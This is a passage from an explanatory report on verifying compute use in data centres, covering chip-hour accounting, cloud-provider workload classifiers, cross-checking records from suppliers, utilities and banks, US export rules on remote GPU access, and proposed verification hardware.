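Cryptographic proofs could confirm the calculation without repeating it, but they are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that preparing and generating the proofs for one 2,000-token answer would take about 41 days.

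The verifier can use the same approach for other declared workloads. To check training, it can start from one saved copy of the model, repeat the training steps that led to the next saved copy, and compare its result with that copy. To check a render farm, it could re-render some frames from the stored scene files.

A successful re-run shows that the declared calculation gives the declared result. Baker and colleagues point out that the verifier must also make sure the operator couldn't have produced the record without doing the work. The verifier could require the operator to include a number supplied only shortly beforehand, and could check the log for duplicate entries and the code for unnecessary calculations. Researchers have tested only some of these safeguards, and mostly for training. Even if the safeguards work, they show only that the sampled work ran, not what the chips did between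 the logged requests.

### Accounting for the rest of the chips' time

The verifier therefore has to compare the confirmed work with the time available. Scher and Thiergart propose that a data centre keep a register of what its chips do, and that it then show that the unexplained chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) are too few for a forbidden run. A verifier could count chip-hours with a meter on each server's power supply.

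A verifier should first make sure that it has found every chip. Parshall suggests comparing the grid supply with readings from meters inside the site, which could show whether power is going to an undeclared room. This comparison can put an upper limit on the energy available to hidden chips, but it can't show what the declared chips used their energy for.

The verifier then has to convert the declared work into chip-hours. Baker and colleagues give a formula:

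chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

Utilization here is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic capacity used for useful work. It can range from below 1 percent to about 90 percent, depending on the job, the chips and the software.

Suppose the invented site declares 500 million requests a day, each with 6,000 tokens, on a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. At two operations per weight, that is 6 × 10^23 operations a day. The site's 36,000 H100s provide 864,000 chip-hours a day. The declared requests would use about 843,000 of those chip-hours at 20 percent utilization, which is nearly the whole site, but only 421,000 at 40 percent. In the second case, the unused chip-hours would equal more than 18,000 chips running around the clock, easily enough for a nine-month run of 10^26 operations.

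An honest operator with inefficient software could appear to be hiding a large training run. If the verifier assumed low utilization to avoid this false alarm, it might miss a real hidden run. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming the best utilization that operators achieve in practice on similar work, and helping honest operators reach it. The verifier could also time the declared work on the same kind of chips to see whether it runs unusually slowly at the site.

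These checks are hardest to apply to GPU rental, because the verifier would need the tenant's code, data and cooperation to re-run any of the work. Without them, it can confirm only how many chip-hours the tenant rented.

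## What providers' and customers' records can show

A rental company's bills show who rented which chips and for how long. The company usually also knows how its network links those chips and how much data they exchange, without opening a tenant's files. With these records, a provider can pick out the few tenants that could be training a large model. A verifier that suspects the provider needs matching records from people the provider doesn't control.

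### What a provider knows without reading a tenant's data

Heim and colleagues list the records that providers keep and how easily a tenant could falsify each kind. Customer details are the least reliable because a dishonest tenant can fake many of them. They typically include names, billing addresses, card details, login times and IP addresses. For customers who want enough chips to train a frontier model, Heim and colleagues suggest the closer checks that banks make on risky clients, which establish who ultimately owns the customer, if necessary by commissioning an intelligence report.

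The hardware and hours on the bill are much harder to fake than the customer's stated purpose. The provider also knows how the chips are connected, because it built the network. A request for tens of thousands of accelerators on one fast network is a much stronger sign of large-scale training than many small rentals are.

Providers collect technical readings for a whole cluster (a group of linked servers), including power use and traffic between servers. Some providers also record how busy each server's chips and memory are. A tenant could change these readings by changing its software, but that would probably slow its job. The server-level readings carry some privacy risk because they could reveal details of the tenant's data.

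Cloud providers normally can't see a tenant's code, training data or settings, so the readings can suggest that a tenant is training a model but not what the model is.

### How a provider could sort large jobs

Heim and colleagues describe a process that begins, before any customer arrives, with the provider listing which of its rental hardware could train a frontier model efficiently. This list may be short, because providers tend to specialise. The provider then runs known jobs on that hardware and uses the readings to set thresholds or train a classifier. It can then check customers' declarations against the results.

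In 2024, a frontier training run was expected to use tens of thousands of accelerators at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. Live chatbot serving should produce more internet traffic, because users send requests all day. Batch inference is harder to distinguish from training, because it can also keep chips steadily busy with little internet traffic.

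Suppose the hypothetical 50 MW site has 36,000 H100s. A chatbot company rents 16,000, a developer that says it trains several small models rents 8,000, and ten other tenants rent 1,000 each. The remaining 2,000 are spare. Each of the ten small tenants has too few chips for a run of 10^26 operations at this site, so the provider can focus on the two large tenants first.

The provider can use rental hours to estimate how soon a run by the chatbot company or the developer could cross the threshold of 10^26 operations. At the rate assumed earlier, the chatbot company's chips could reach it in about six months and the developer's in a year. Using 8-bit numbers could halve those times, so the provider has about three months to confirm the chatbot company's declaration.

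A classifier won't settle the developer's case, because it will correctly classify the work as training. The developer would have to show how it divided the chips among its models, and the provider could compare that account with the network traffic. If the developer is training eight models at once on 1,000 chips each, there should be heavy traffic within each group and little between groups. If all 8,000 chips exchange results for weeks, the declaration is wrong or out of date.

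Some of the classifiers mentioned earlier were trained on an MIT dataset of more than 3,000 jobs and could distinguish ten kinds of AI model with 95 percent accuracy. Such studies covered only a few types of hardware, so their results may not carry over to a busy commercial cloud.

Rahman and Tajdari have since tested a wider range of chips and jobs. Besides achieving the 98 percent accuracy described earlier, they found that five seconds of readings worked almost as well as thirty. Classifiers trained on one data-centre chip were usually more than 90 percent accurate on another, but those trained on a consumer card often fell below 50 percent on data-centre chips. A marketplace that lists both would therefore need training examples from both. Accuracy averaged 92 to 95 percent on disguised jobs of a kind the classifier had not seen, but was only 43 to 87 percent on the hardest cases.

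The study's classifier reports a probability, so each user can choose how cautious to be. A regulator watching a suspicious site might accept more false alarms to avoid missing a run, while a cloud company would want stronger evidence before accusing a customer. The largest jobs in the study ran on only eight data-centre chips, so a provider would still need to test the classifier on its own clusters.

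Slowdown also limits which methods a provider can use. Rahman and Tajdari's readings don't noticeably slow the work. The two also describe WAVE, a method that reads more detailed counters but adds 1,200 to 5,300 percent to the running time. A provider might use WAVE on a short sample, but could hardly monitor a tenant's chips with it all month.

A tenant could spread one run over several providers, but Rahman and Tajdari cite Seferis and Fist (2025) as arguing that this is detectable if each provider can reliably classify the jobs on its own chips.

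### When the provider is the suspect

A careful operator under suspicion could falsify its invoices, customer list and monitoring software so that they all agree. The verifier therefore needs records from people who keep them for their own reasons and would take a risk by falsifying them.

Scher and Thiergart would start with the chips. The supply chain for AI chips is narrow, so a verifier can find out how many a manufacturer made and where they went. Inspectors can compare the number sent to a site with the number they count there. Scher and Thiergart say governments could start such inspections immediately if they agreed to give inspectors access.

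The next step is to compare these counts with records from the utility, the tenants, their banks and the network carrier. The table lists what each source's records should show for the invented site over 30 days if the declaration is true and the tenants use all their chips. It assumes 1.4 kW per busy chip and the October price of $2.74 an hour.

| Who keeps the record | What it should show |
| --- | --- |
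| Chip supplier | 36,000 H100s delivered in 4,500 servers |
| Inspectors | The same chips, with matching serial numbers |
| Utility | About 35 gigawatt-hours of electricity |
| Tenants | 24.5 million chip-hours across twelve customers |
| Banks | About $67 million in rent |
| Network carrier | About 7 terabytes a day of text for the chatbot company |
| Staff | People who set up and repaired each tenant's machines |

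If the ten small tenants didn't exist and the operator were training its own model on the 10,000 chips supposedly rented to them, it could reach 10^26 operations in less than ten months. The supplier's, inspectors' and utility's records would still match the declaration, because the chips would be in the building and drawing power either way. But nobody outside could confirm 7.2 million chip-hours a month, and about $20 million of the rent would not come from real customers. The employees who supposedly look after those tenants would never have dealt with them.

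Agreement between records supports a claim only if the records would disagree if the claim were false. Delivery and power records can expose undeclared chips, while tenants, banks and staff can expose a fake customer. A verifier that collected only delivery and power records could have three sources that agree and still miss a training run declared as a fake customer's work.

The records are unlikely to agree exactly, because tenants pay late, machines break, and the power each chip needs is uncertain. A 5 percent gap in the month's rental hours equals 1,700 chips running all the time, which would need more than four and a half years to reach 10^26 operations. A persistent gap of 12 percent equals about 4,000 chips, enough to reach that total in two years. The verifier could reasonably ask for an explanation when the gap is somewhere between these two sizes, or when it is smaller if the same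 chips account for it every month.

Each outside source has weaknesses. A tenant may be helping the operator. The carrier can measure how much data enters and leaves the site but may not know which customer it belongs to. The supplier's records become less useful if the operator later moves servers between buildings, so the inspectors' count matters.

Staff can explain things that don't appear on invoices, such as why one hall is closed to most technicians. Baker and colleagues say governments could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews with relatively little preparation. They want the programmes to be narrow and the reports to stay out of public view. Loyal employees may keep quiet, so a lack of reports is only weak evidence that their employer is honest.

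### What American law requires

As of December 2026, American law regulates who may rent advanced chips more than how renters use them. The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal on identity checks and training reports appears never to have taken effect. A bill that two members of the House introduced in June 2026 would let providers report suspected misuse voluntarily, which suggests that reporting is not already compulsory.

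The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the position in 2009 that renting out computing was not an export, and confirmed it in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company that could not legally buy an advanced American chip could therefore rent one in another country.

BIS narrowed that gap with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round limits on chip shipments. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, including China.

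The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s, which draw roughly 1 MW. One customer renting all of them would need about ten years to complete a run of 10^26 operations. The rule therefore covers much smaller rentals than a verifier would need to check for frontier training.

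Linked data centres count together if they share resources and work as a single unit. The rule also applies if an operator first uses the chips for something else and later rents them to covered companies. Data centres already serving such companies above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, so the details may change.

The rule may help a verifier most through its effect on chip suppliers, which now have a legal reason to ask who a data centre's tenants are and who owns them. If a supplier keeps the answers, a second copy of the tenant list will exist outside the operator's control. But the supplier gets the names from the operator, so they still need checking like any other declaration.

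BIS already gets some of this information under a separate rule from January 2026. The rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), changed how the bureau reviews applications to export Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips to China. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, exporters must describe how the buyer will prevent remote access by prohibited users, and must list any intended cloud customers in certain countries, including Belarus, China and Cuba.

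Congress has considered giving BIS clearer authority over rentals. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. The bill would allow BIS to regulate remote access itself, issue licences for it and penalise violations, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The November rule instead controls what happens to the chips. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reports that the bill was still moving through Congress on July 30.

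How much the Remote Access Security Act achieves could depend on its definition of a cloud service. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly and recommends broadening the definition. The Office of Senator McCormick (2025) presented that version as a way to close a gap that lets "bad actors" train models on American chips without a licence.

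The June bill, the Cloud Security Act, would give companies the legal clarity they need to report misuse, according to Josh Gottheimer, one of its sponsors, quoted in IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). That might help an honest provider that suspects a tenant, but it would do nothing about a provider that is itself breaking the rules, since that provider would not report itself.

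### Duties in the European Union and China

Under the most relevant EU energy rule, data centres with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment must report their energy use, data traffic and the amount of data they store and process, according to sources that Heim and colleagues cite. The invented site is about a hundred times that size. If its operator claimed to render films but reported very little stored data, it would contradict itself in a report written for another purpose. However, these reports cover whole sites and don't break the figures down by tenant.

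Heim and colleagues observed in 2024 that the EU's AI Act lacked practical means of enforcement such as random spot checks. They counted China among the governments then trying to require reports from AI companies and computing providers. It is unclear whether Chinese providers must now report large training jobs to their government. Even if they must, a foreign verifier would need an agreement with China to see the reports.

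### Who should see which records

A cloud company can see its customers' billing records, but a foreign inspector has no general right to those records, to bank statements or to a tenant's usage logs. The inspector would need either a treaty granting that right or the agreement of both the tenants and the operator.

Heim and colleagues propose letting regulators ask for general figures on how much computing a customer used. The provider would release more detailed records only if an investigation or court case required them. They compare this to a tax office, which audits only selected returns.

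At the invented site, the regulator could begin with a list of the twelve rentals that gives only the number of chips and the hours for each. It would then ask for the names and declarations of the two large tenants. If it suspected the operator, it would also need to confirm that the ten small tenants exist, which it could do by checking their identities and payments, without learning what they compute. No tenant would have to hand over a model or its training data at this stage.

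This limits the intrusion but doesn't remove the trade bodies' objection to collecting identities. A company may want to keep its dealings with a cloud provider secret from competitors, even if its code is safe. The verifier can reduce the risk by keeping the list short and deleting names once it has checked them, but someone outside the provider still has to learn who the tenants are.

### How layered schemes answer the privacy objection

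The objection is much stronger when the tenant is a government. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that military and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might cover even that work. A state could then fear that proving its compliance would expose its secrets. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff.

The proposed solution gives machines access to more information than people get. Each site would contain verification hardware built for a narrow purpose and send its evidence to the jointly inspected data centre described earlier. Inspectors would need to learn only whether the work complied with the rules. Both governments would still have to trust the equipment, software and building, so they would need to inspect all three jointly.

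Baker and colleagues apply a similar idea to several of their six layers. Security features in a chip could keep traces of what it does, and network taps could copy data passing between chips. Software would compare this evidence with the operator's declaration without revealing secrets to the verifier. Each layer should be able to verify compliance by itself once it is fully built.

The proposal also acknowledges that the verification system could become a tool for spying or control. Limiting it to very large, long-running jobs, as proposed, would exclude nearly all ordinary cloud customers. Both sides would vet the taps and sensors before installing them. If a device could also shut down chips, several parties would have to approve its use, so no single government could switch off a rival's data centre.

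These answers protect models, code and data better than they protect business relationships. They also require equipment that governments can't yet rely on. A verifier starting now can use the checks in the first three rows of the table below, but the others range from partly ready to unbuilt.

| Evidence | What exists | What is still missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rental, payment and delivery records | Companies already keep them | A legal right to see them |
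| Inspections and chip counts | Methods that need no new technology | Permission to enter |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Established methods from other fields | Evidence of how well they work here |
| Chip counters | A tested classifier that providers could use on tenants | Protection against an operator that alters the readings |
| Power and other outside sensors | Some versions that could fit existing chips | Tamper-proof enclosures and trusted computers to analyse the results |
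| Network taps | Designs that could fit existing chips | Suitable taps and software, with new surrounding hardware for the strongest versions |
| Security features in chips | Basic versions, already common | Designs that rival states can trust, and new chips that use them |

Some of the missing hardware would work with existing AI chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that sits beside the chip, saves snapshots of the chip's memory and compares them with the declared work. A tamper-resistant enclosure could destroy the chip if someone tried to interfere. In November 2024, they thought one version could be ready in less than two years. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed the network taps and the software to analyse the taps' data as open problems.

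Nvidia's chips already offer confidential computing, which can restrict a chip to approved code and hide the data from outsiders. A cloud company could use it to let a tenant prove facts about its work without revealing the model. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips are secure enough against a well-funded state, so confidential computing is better suited to checking a commercial tenant than a government that controls the building.
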